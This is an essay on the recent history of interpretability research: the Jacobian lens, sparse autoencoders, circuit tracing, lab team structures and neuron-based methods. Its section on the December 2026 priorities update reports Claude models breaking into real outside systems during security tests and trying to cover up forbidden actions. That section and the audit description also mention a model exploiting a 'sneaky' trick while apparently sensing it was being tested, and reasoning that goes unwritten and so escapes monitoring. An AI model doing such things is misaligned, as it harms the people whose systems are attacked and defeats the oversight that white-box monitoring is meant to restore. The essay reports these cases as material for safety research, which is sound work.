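A Jacobian is a table of slopes. For an activation h at some layer, it lists how much the score of each possible output word would change if each entry of h changed slightly. These slopes depend on the context. The lens averages them over a large number of contexts to get one table J̄ for each layer, and then computes

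word scores = J̄h

The words with the highest scores are the lens's reading of the activation.

In a made-up example, raising the activation's first entry by 1 raises the score for "rabbit" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, so the average slope is 2. If that entry is 1.5 in a new prompt, it adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the score for "rabbit", and the other entries add their own amounts. Averaging is meant to identify what generally makes the model more likely to say a word, rather than what raises the word's score in one particular sentence.

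An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix the model uses to choose words at its last layer. This works only to the extent that the middle layers represent words the same way the last layer does. The Jacobian lens measures how later layers transform the activation, so it doesn't need the representations to match.

In the middle layers of Claude, the lens showed a small, changing set of words that the model was not writing. These words named concepts the model seemed to be using, rather than copying the prompt or predicting the next word. The researchers called the space of these representations the J-space. According to a summary by the vendor Apolo, removing it destroyed flexible reasoning but left the model able to write fluent text. This is stronger evidence than the word lists alone because it shows that the model uses these representations for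 some tasks and not others.

The researchers compared the J-space to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a mental picture but not the adjustments that keep their body upright. The comparison is about function and does not settle whether Claude experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work from a neuroscientific perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed it with Lindsey in May and June, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

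The lens is attractive for safety work because it quickly lists concepts that a model is using but not mentioning. However, it lists only single tokens, so it handles ideas with no one-word name awkwardly, and its readings are noisy. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, from a fellowship project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The original lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, although some positions contribute slopes that are mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. The result is still one table per layer, and it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

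### The December 2026 update

Lindsey (2026) described the change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. He wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, by decomposing a model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This agenda covers both the dictionaries and the attribution graphs. Over the previous year, he wrote, the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

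One of Lindsey's reasons was monitoring. Developers mostly watch for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, or chain of thought. This fails if the model can do the important thinking without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He concluded that developing and deploying "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, had become more urgent.

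According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic does not yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be its main defence. These methods can already catch some problems that reading the output would miss.

Another reason was that Claude had started to cause real incidents. Lindsey mentioned attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. How bad this behaviour was depends partly on whether the models noticed that the targets were real. Lindsey pointed out that interpretability is a natural way to investigate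 what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

In such an investigation, according to Sina, researchers change the context, sample the model's response again, study the activations and try to locate the parts of the network responsible. AI agents have made some early progress in locating them.

The team also wants to understand how training generalises. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who could see what a model had learned, and not just how it answered test questions, might be able to predict where good behaviour would fail.

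These reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. Its team changed course after its SAEs performed worse than a linear probe and after it came to doubt complete reverse-engineering. Lindsey first cited the growing demand for safety work. Sina adds that complete reverse-engineering had come to look extremely difficult, but the article mixes Lindsey's views with its author's own. Templeton and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about complete dictionaries in 2024, so Anthropic already knew of the difficulty when the incidents gave the team more urgent work.

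### SAEs and circuits after the shift

Anthropic continued to use dictionaries. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit that used them alongside two other kinds of tool. When an early version of the model discovered and exploited a trick that it called "sneaky", SAE features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active. Output from an NLA-style verbalizer suggested that the model privately regarded the situation as a safety test in about 6.5% of the audit's turns. The auditors also measured the model's awareness of being tested, using vectors made by contrasting two sets of prompts. One of the SAE features is number 1,655,515, so if Anthropic numbers them consecutively, the dictionary had well over a million features.

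The features are consistent with the incident, but a feature for software vulnerabilities should be active whenever a model works on a vulnerability, with or without permission. Like the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, it would make a poor alarm on its own.

Dictionary features also helped to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a study of 129 questions with two possible answers each. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

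The explanation involves attention, which the 2025 attribution graphs left out. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, and takes most of its information from the tokens where the two match best. In the harmful version, harm-detection features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This is a good result for dictionary learning because the features led the researchers to a change that nearly removed the behaviour, but it covers a narrow task on an older model.

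More basic research also continued. In June 2026 Anthropic published work from its fellowship programme on a variant called the turn-averaged SAE. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a problem that would remain even with a perfect dictionary, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features in different layers affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore appear to have a strong connection that the model never uses. In Haiku, many of the connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To study such connections closely, Turner and colleagues returned to a one-layer transformer, like the one Anthropic's researchers had used in 2023.

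Other researchers at the company tried doing without dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the ordinary neurons of open models, which require no extra training. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons using the texts that activated them, automatic descriptions and readings from the Jacobian lens. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Since 2023 the case for SAEs had rested partly on neurons performing worse, so this result makes it less clear how much a dictionary adds for such tasks.

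### What the engineers build now

Anthropic's job advertisements from April and August 2026 give some idea of how the engineering has changed. They list work including steered inference, audit pipelines, managing petabytes of data and secure access to model weights. In one, Anthropic described engineering as a bottleneck.

Steered inference means changing a model's internal activations as it runs, as the team did with Sonnet 4.5. This is hard to do quickly because serving software processes many requests in one batch, and each may need a different change. Secure access matters because white-box tools require the model's weights, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and because audits before release involve a model that few people are allowed to use.

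Much of this work resembles that in the 2024 advertisement, which also emphasised large data, reliable cluster jobs and access to a model's internals. The stated purpose of the work has changed, however. In 2024 the "engineering challenge" was to overcome superposition by training bigger dictionaries, while audit pipelines are meant to apply a range of tools to each new model. An advertisement for engineers will naturally stress the need for engineering, so the word "bottleneck" is weak evidence about what was holding back the research.

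A better guide to which of the older systems are still useful is what each method requires:

| Method | What researchers have to build or train |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A large store of shuffled activations, an autoencoder split across many cards, displays for millions of features |
| Steering vector | Two sets of prompts, software for changing activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text, two more language models, reinforcement learning |
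| Jacobian lens | Slopes averaged over many contexts, one table per layer |

The systems for recording and changing activations probably carried over best. All four methods read activations, and researchers test most of the findings by changing those activations. Displays of the texts that activate a feature also work for neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's method shows. The software for splitting a large autoencoder across cards, and the scaling laws for choosing its size, are much more specialised. An NLA needs neither, because its two halves are language models, which a company like Anthropic already has systems to train.

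Six of the NLA paper's authors had also worked on earlier interpretability projects. Adam Pearce had worked on the feature displays for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Lindsey came from the core group behind circuit tracing. Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing had worked with SAEs at OpenAI, where Wu managed the researchers who built the GPT-4 dictionary and Mossing helped find the features linked to emergent misalignment. Chalnev, a researcher outside Anthropic, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, so the basic idea did not depend on a large lab. Anthropic's contribution was to make it work on its largest models and test it in real audits.

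## How the labs' teams compare, and what the engineering made possible

The three labs ran similar projects with teams of very different sizes, so comparing them gives some idea of how a large team helped.

| Project | Authors | Leads | Main systems | Largest dictionary | Released | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one-layer model (2023) | 24 or 25 | Henighan, Olah, Carter | Autoencoder training, feature browser | 131,072 features | Browser for 90 dictionaries | Scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet |
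| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 26 | Henighan, Olah, Carter | Activation collection, shuffle, training across cards, displays, steering | 34 million | Example texts for features, a 24-hour public demonstration | Circuit tracing |
| Anthropic, circuit tracing (2025) | 27 | Lindsey, Ameisen, Batson | Cross-layer transcoder training, graph pruning, graph interface | 30 million over all layers | Open-source library for open models | Safety audits |
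| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 9 | Gao, Wu | Training in 512 shards, GPU kernels that skip zeros | 16 million | Code, GPT-2 autoencoders, feature browser | Misalignment features, weight-sparse models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope (2024) | 10 | Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum | Activation store, shared data servers | About 1 million | More than 2,000 autoencoders | Tested autoencoders against probes |
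| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Mostly one person's work | McDougall | Training for tools that span several layers | Over 1 trillion parameters across all dictionaries | Dictionaries for every layer of five models | Practical safety problems |

The number of authors had little to do with the size of the dictionary. OpenAI's nine authors ended up with more live features than Anthropic's 26. But Anthropic's group was unusually stable. Ten people are listed as authors on all three of its projects, and 18 of the Sonnet paper's 26 authors went on to circuit tracing. At OpenAI, only Leo Gao moved from the GPT-4 dictionary to the weight-sparse models. Stability matters more for a team that relies on its own software, because the people who built a tool usually know best how to change it.

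### Leads and engineers

People often picture these teams as a few research leads who have the ideas and many engineers who carry them out. If that were right, the leads would write little software and the engineers would run few experiments of their own.

Anthropic comes closest. According to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job page, a manager works alongside a research lead who manages no staff. The manager turns research ideas into concrete goals, oversees the work and hires people. The Sonnet project had that structure, with Olah as research lead and Carter as manager. Anthropic prefers large teams because, according to the same page, it believes that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science", and it works on just a few large efforts at a time. In an organisation like that, a small number of people probably do decide what many others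 work on.

The picture is less accurate about what the others do. Anthropic listed implementing and analysing experiments as the first responsibility in a version of its research engineer advertisement written after the circuit tracing papers. It wanted at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience of AI research, but treated experience with transformers as a bonus. The salary range was $315,000 to $560,000, compared with $340,000 to $425,000 for the manager. Pay is a rough guide to influence, and the two advertisements may date from different times. Still, Anthropic would be unlikely to offer some engineers more than their managers if it saw engineers as people who carry out others' ideas.

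According to the papers' credits, some people also did both research and engineering. Henighan led the Sonnet project and wrote some of its software. Conerly mainly built systems but also influenced how the team judged new ideas. Lindsey built the steering interface and led the Haiku paper a year later.

OpenAI's GPT-4 project was a clear exception, since Gao was both its main researcher and its main engineer. At Google DeepMind, most of the small group behind the first Gemma Scope did several jobs, and McDougall had nobody to direct for most of the work on Gemma Scope 2.

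All three teams depended on engineers they didn't direct, such as those who trained the language models and ran the clusters. If those engineers are counted, every project in the table, including McDougall's, had "many engineers" behind it. An outside group would probably find their work the hardest part to replace.

### What each result needed

One way to classify the results is to ask what would have stopped the project if it had been missing.

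| Result | Main requirements | Within reach of a small outside group? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons | One good idea | Yes, and one group did it |
| Millions of features in Sonnet and GPT-4 | Access to the models, compute, skilled engineers | No |
| TopK, JumpReLU and remedies for dead features | Good ideas, moderate compute for testing | Mostly |
| Gemma Scope | Compute and storage | No |
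| Attribution graphs for Haiku | Access to the model, compute, several engineers | The basic method, but not the findings about Haiku |
| Autoencoders lose to linear probes | Published dictionaries, labelled data | Yes |
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 during its audit | Access to an unreleased model | No, although the technique is simple |
| Natural language autoencoders | One good idea, a lot of compute | On open models |
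| Jacobian lens | One good idea | On open models |

Researchers outside the labs had plenty of ideas, and most of their work needed only a small model. Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to a neuroscience-inspired paper by Olshausen and Field, and note that Yun and others had applied a version of it to transformers in 2021. By the time the Sonnet paper appeared, Wright and Sharkey had proposed a fix for shrinkage, and other researchers had published autoencoders for GPT-2 and tried the method on models that process images or play Othello.

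Lack of access to commercial models is a real barrier for outside researchers, but some of the experiments needed only a chat model. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Sonnet that seemed to represent the role of an AI assistant. When they set the feature to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, its usual answer, that it was an AI created by Anthropic, changed to a claim that it was a person. Anyone can try something similar on the chat versions of Gemma, using Google DeepMind's dictionaries. But outsiders could not have shown that dictionary learning worked on a model that a company was selling, or checked an unreleased model before launch.

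The case for needing many engineers is weaker. Anthropic credited at least ten people with work on the Sonnet systems, while Gao built most of OpenAI's training system himself. But few people could have done that, and OpenAI's project had a narrower aim, with no steering demonstrations on the scale of Anthropic's. Anthropic's extra people seem to have widened the analysis, adding better displays, a steering interface and studies of which concepts were missing, rather than increased the number of working features. Two projects with secret models and budgets can't settle the matter, but they do show that a small team can build a large dictionary if its engineers are very good and the lab already has the computers.

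Small groups now produce a good deal of the work inside Anthropic too. Turner and two colleagues used a one-layer model to study misleading connections between features. The turn-averaged autoencoder had three authors, and the J++ lens, introduced in Anthropic's October 2026 update, had two. Those two researchers borrowed an improvement from the R-lens, a variant described on the forum LessWrong, and released their code and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. All of this happened within about three months of the original lens. These people had colleagues and computers that most small groups lack, so their work is only partial evidence of what outsiders could do.

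Small groups can check only part of the work on circuit tracing. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. This suits a small group because it doesn't need a large model and there is a known answer to compare the graph with. But such a replication tests only the method, and can't show whether Haiku really plans its rhymes.

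### Goodfire's work on a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire, a startup, collected activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. It published its account on 25 February 2026 under the names of Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross, without saying how many people did the work. The account is the best available comparison with the labs because it describes the engineering in detail, but it is also partly an advertisement and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

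Goodfire's engineers started with SGLang, a free program for running large language models efficiently. They changed it as little as possible, and much of the skill was in finding what they could leave out.

A language model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time, which is much slower. Goodfire already had the texts it wanted to study, so the model didn't have to generate any, and the engineers could ignore a set of SGLang optimisations that mainly speed up generation.

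Kimi is too big for one GPU, so SGLang divides each layer among eight, and for part of the calculation each GPU has only a piece of the result. The engineers recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined these pieces, so they didn't have to write their own code to do so.

The remaining problem was that GPUs compute faster than disks can write. If the model had to wait for the disk after each batch, most of the speed would be lost. Goodfire split the job into three steps that run at the same time:

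1. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved part of its own memory, which is quick, and continues with the next batch. The software puts a short note in a queue saying where the copy is and which tokens it came from.
2. A separate process on the main processor reads the note, waits for the copy to finish, and moves the activations to ordinary memory.
3. Another process sorts the batch back into separate documents, labels every activation with its position in the text, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

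The finished system needed six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware, or about 13,400 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the engineering saved about $39,000. That is around six weeks' pay for an engineer at the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range, so three engineers who spent more than two weeks each on the system would have cost more than they saved on this one run. The investment makes more sense if the company plans many runs, or if researchers do better work when they get their data the next morning instead of a week later. Goodfire also built its steering software on the same system, so that tool took less work to build.

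The company then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used its features to change Kimi's written reasoning as the model produced it. Latent Space describes a live demonstration of amplifying a feature for "Gen-Z slang", which Goodfire had found using automatic labels from a language model. The post gives no dictionary size or reconstruction error, so this dictionary's quality cannot be compared with that of the dictionaries in the table.

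The project was smaller than the size of the model suggests. Goodfire stored about 33 terabytes from a single layer, while the first Gemma Scope project stored nearly 700 times as much from much smaller models. A complete set of dictionaries for Kimi would be a much larger project.

Even so, Goodfire's work weakens the argument that only the big labs can do this. The weights of very large models are now public, and so is most of the software for running them. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reported that Goodfire used its own inference engine to study DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model with 671 billion parameters. For Kimi, Goodfire could adapt a publicly available engine. It released two autoencoders for R1 and one of the datasets used to train them.

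Goodfire sells interpretability, which gives it a reason to present the work as both difficult and worthwhile. Rakuten, a Japanese customer, uses Goodfire's methods to stop private customer data from reaching outside suppliers. Latent Space's notes say the detector had to work in English and Japanese, and Goodfire couldn't train it on real customers' data. They also say that autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained directly on activations, including at detecting private data and harmful intent. Goodfire's commercial interest gives it little reason to invent that result, which agrees with what Google DeepMind found.

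### People who changed labs

Many people have moved between the teams. Bylines show where someone worked when a paper came out, but not when or why they moved, so the moves described here are a minimum.

Anthropic's interpretability team grew partly out of other companies. Anthropic's job pages list GPT-3, an OpenAI project, among the research its staff did before the company existed. Nanda co-authored Anthropic's 2022 work on neurons and later ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

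OpenAI seems to have lost the most people. A 2023 OpenAI paper on using a language model to explain neurons had ten authors. Five of them have since left OpenAI or published with another company: Sutskever and Leike left, Wu and Mossing have published with Anthropic, and Cammarata is at Goodfire. Goodfire is also one of OpenAI's outside assessors. OpenAI's published rules for these assessors cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which are sensible precautions because Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire.

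The labs have also recruited people who first became known for work done elsewhere. Hoagy Cunningham joined Anthropic after working on the independent 2023 paper. Wes Gurnee was still an outside researcher when the Sonnet paper cited his work on the errors that autoencoders leave behind. A year later he was at Anthropic, as a core contributor to circuit tracing. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the study that found autoencoders added almost nothing to ordinary probes. Kantamneni later published with Anthropic, and Engels co-wrote Google DeepMind's essay about pragmatic interpretability.

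McDougall worked on both the Sonnet paper and the circuit tracing papers at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind, where Gemma Scope 2 combined Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders with DeepMind's JumpReLU and Gao's GPU software. All three methods were public by then, so he might have been able to do this work without having been at Anthropic, but people who have worked with a method usually know details that never appear in a paper.

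Because of these moves, the three labs' work does not really provide independent tests of dictionary learning. The labs shared people, published methods and many assumptions, so the fact that all three invested in it at about the same time is weaker evidence than it might seem. The same applies to their later change of direction, although the labs gave different reasons for it.

### Coding agents and the need for engineers

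AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could reduce the number of engineers such projects need. The projects described here provide only indirect evidence about whether this has happened.

McDougall's reuse of his colleagues' code could explain most of the saving in staff on Gemma Scope 2, without any help from coding agents. It's also unclear whether agents helped the three people named on Goodfire's post, which discusses design decisions at length but doesn't mention coding agents.

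In 2026 Anthropic was still advertising for engineers and describing engineering as a bottleneck in its interpretability work, although its engineers presumably had some of the best coding models in the world. The company would have had little reason to keep looking for more engineers if agents had replaced most of what they do. But a team can need fewer engineers for each project and still hire more if it takes on enough new projects. Auditing every new model before release adds a lot of work that hardly existed in 2024.

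Some of the engineering should suit agents well because a program can check the result. An engineer who speeds up the collection of activations can run a few texts through both the slow and fast versions and compare the numbers. Similarly, a program can check that a new shuffle returns every activation exactly once. Choices like Goodfire's decision to leave out part of SGLang are harder to check, because they depend on what the researchers will want next. Agents will probably take over the checkable parts first, which would leave fewer engineers spending more of their time on design.

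The effect is easier to see in analysis. In 2025, a trained person needed an hour or two to trace one attribution graph. By 2026, AI agents were selecting neurons to study, investigating a model with a hidden objective, and helping to locate the parts of a network behind an incident. Using agents this way saves researchers at least as much time as it saves engineers, and makes the old division between the two roles even less useful.

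Agents can also write faster GPU code, as Gao did by hand, but that only reduces the compute a project needs. Even OpenAI ran short of compute for its largest autoencoder, and a small group with excellent coding agents would run out much sooner.

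## What concentrating on one method left unexplored

From 2023 to 2025, the interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put much of their effort into dictionary learning. This left their researchers less time for other approaches, so the field may have tested fewer methods and hypotheses. Testing a variety was worthwhile because nobody knew in 2023 which method would turn out best.

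### How a field can narrow

Methods that a lab hasn't built software for can take more work to use. Once a lab has a dictionary for a model, looking up a feature takes minutes, while an unrelated method may need weeks of new code. A team that kept using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) where something simpler worked better would be evidence that this affects the choice of method. Google DeepMind's team partly fits, since it spent most of 2024 improving SAEs before comparing them with linear probes. But it stopped prioritising SAEs once it had the results, so its earlier work on them doesn't seem to have held it back for long.

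Researchers avoided individual neurons because they believed neurons were unreadable. Infrastructure does not explain this choice, since neurons come with the model and need no extra training, so they always took less work to study than SAE features. The shared belief probably did more than infrastructure to narrow the field here.

The effect of hiring is harder to judge. A team that needs a large cluster recruits people who can run one, and they may then favour problems that a cluster can solve. The labs don't publish what would be needed to show this, namely what new staff worked on and what rejected applicants had wanted to do. Anthropic advertised for engineers with experience of large systems and didn't ask for interpretability experience, but it also expected them to design experiments. Its fellowship programme works against any such narrowing by bringing in outsiders for short projects,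 and at least two fellows have recently worked on neurons.

Outside researchers also have good reasons to follow the large labs, which publish the best-known results, release tools and offer jobs. If they did follow the labs, the share of outside papers on dictionary learning should have risen after each big release, and the share on other methods should have fallen. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons, as you would expect if researchers had followed the labs. But influence ran in both directions, since an outside group published on SAEs a few weeks before Anthropic did.

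### How many people work on what

The 2025 "Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety" estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on *Reverse engineering*, which involves splitting models into interacting components and working out what they compute. It estimates that 30 to 60 work on *Other interpretability*, which covers work that fits no other category.

Neither figure covers dictionary learning alone. The reverse engineering page names Chris Olah and Leo Gao, who led dictionary projects, alongside researchers who work on rival methods. Adding the two figures could count some people twice, because both pages name Lee Sharkey and list one of the same papers. Anthropic guessed in April 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions worldwide. If the categories are at all comparable, the field at least doubled, so other methods could have gained people even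 if their share of the total fell.

The reverse engineering page lists 30 works from the period, on topics including how models add numbers using trigonometry, how they keep track of what characters believe, and how a network plans moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. Judging by their titles, only the joint study of attribution graphs that Neuronpedia published clearly continues a lab's dictionary project. This is some evidence that the field stayed broad, though a list of papers doesn't show how much time or compute each method received, and the survey may count dictionary work under other headings.

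### Where the improvements began

The main improvements to SAEs and circuit methods came from groups of every size:

| Improvement | Where it began | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE, JumpReLU | Google DeepMind | Small team in a large lab |
| TopK | OpenAI, using an idea from 2013 | Small team in a large lab |
| Transcoders for tracing circuits | MATS, a training programme | Student project |
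| Sparse feature circuits | Several universities | Academic collaboration |
| Crosscoders | Anthropic | Large team |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Anthropic | Large team |

Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, two students mentored by Neel Nanda, did the transcoder work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also credit a paper by Ge and others from the same year as the transcoder work. Samuel Marks, who later joined Anthropic, led the academic work on sparse feature circuits. The method estimates how much each SAE feature affects a model's answer and keeps the most influential ones as the circuit. Anthropic introduced crosscoders, which cover several layers at once, in October 2024, a few months before the related cross-layer transcoder.

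Small groups were therefore able to change the method, including the core of what became Anthropic's circuit tracing. Anthropic's own contributions in the table are the ones that need activations from many layers at once, where a large team has the biggest advantage. But every row is a variation on dictionary learning, so the table doesn't show whether anyone was testing the assumption behind the method, that neurons are too tangled to study directly.

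### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. If he is right, researchers didn't have to untangle networks before studying them, and much of the work on dictionaries was avoidable.

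Cammarata helped build the case he now rejects. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and he knows of no other published example. A famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share.

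His main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, which he blames on an architecture that made the later layers overflow and on weak tools for studying them. He kept the size and training data the same but used architectural improvements that are now standard. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new model's last layer easy to interpret.

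He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a small network that runs out of neurons should use the same neurons for unrelated things. His small networks instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from earlier ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

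The retraining result is good evidence that InceptionV1's messy last layer was a flaw in that design, but weaker evidence about networks in general. The offshoot explanation also needs a test it could fail, because almost any two concepts look related once you have watched a neuron drift from one to the other. One such test would be to train the same network from several random starting points. If networks group concepts by meaning, similar pairs should recur across runs, but if the grouping is arbitrary, a neuron for cars should pick up dogs in one run and something else in the next.

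Some older evidence is also hard to fit into his account. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text, and it doesn't look like a coarse version of one concept.

Finding neurons that each respond to one thing would also not show that superposition is absent. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out that superposition is separate from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several things. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The residual stream, where Anthropic and OpenAI trained their dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4, has no neurons of its own but still has far more to represent than it has dimensions. Researchers can partly get around the lack of neurons by treating the stream as a sum of what neurons and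 attention heads have written to it, but that sum has a great many terms to interpret.

### Reading the neurons of a language model

In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers. For an input x it computes

g = p · x and u = q · x

a = σ(g) × u

where p and q are lists of weights, and σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron then adds a times a fixed output direction to the residual stream. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u = −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes in the opposite direction. If g = −3, the activation is close to zero whatever the sign of u. Researchers therefore treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron, its "poles", as two separate detectors.

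In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

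The essay was informal, and more careful evidence came in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

To see how many neurons matter at once, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Under a 2020 scaling law from OpenAI, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, that is like training the model with about 56% of the compute. By a similar measure, passing a single layer of GPT-4 through OpenAI's dictionary was like training GPT-4 with 10% of the compute. This comparison favours neurons, but it is very rough because the models and tests differ.

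To find out what each neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The predictions were 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Replacing a removed neuron with activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token dataset.

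Comparison with random text is an easy test, since a description that is much too broad could pass. The simulation result is more impressive because it measures an effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

### What other groups found

Before Goodfire's work, Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce had argued that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Researchers had often used the entries of an MLP block's output as the "neurons", but each of those entries mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

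Their test was subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to continue with "does" and not "do", although the nearest noun is plural. To score a circuit, they froze everything outside it at average values and computed

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term measures how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one, and "nothing" means that everything is frozen. If that gap is 4 points for the whole model, 0 for the fully frozen model and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, circuits of roughly 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness. This also required a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, called RelP. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's experiment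 on cities, states and capitals with neurons, and could change the model's answer by steering small groups of them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. Piotrowski works at Anthropic and Shabalin was a fellow there. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they supplied about half or more of all activations (82.8% in the largest Gemma 3 model), which means a lot of the training had gone into rediscovering neurons.

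Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders more than once from different random starts. Of the million features in their largest transcoder, about 22,000 had a close match in another run. They conclude that only neuron features recur in this way, but more than half of those 22,000 matched no neuron. So the larger dictionaries found some stable structure that neurons lack, although not much for their size.

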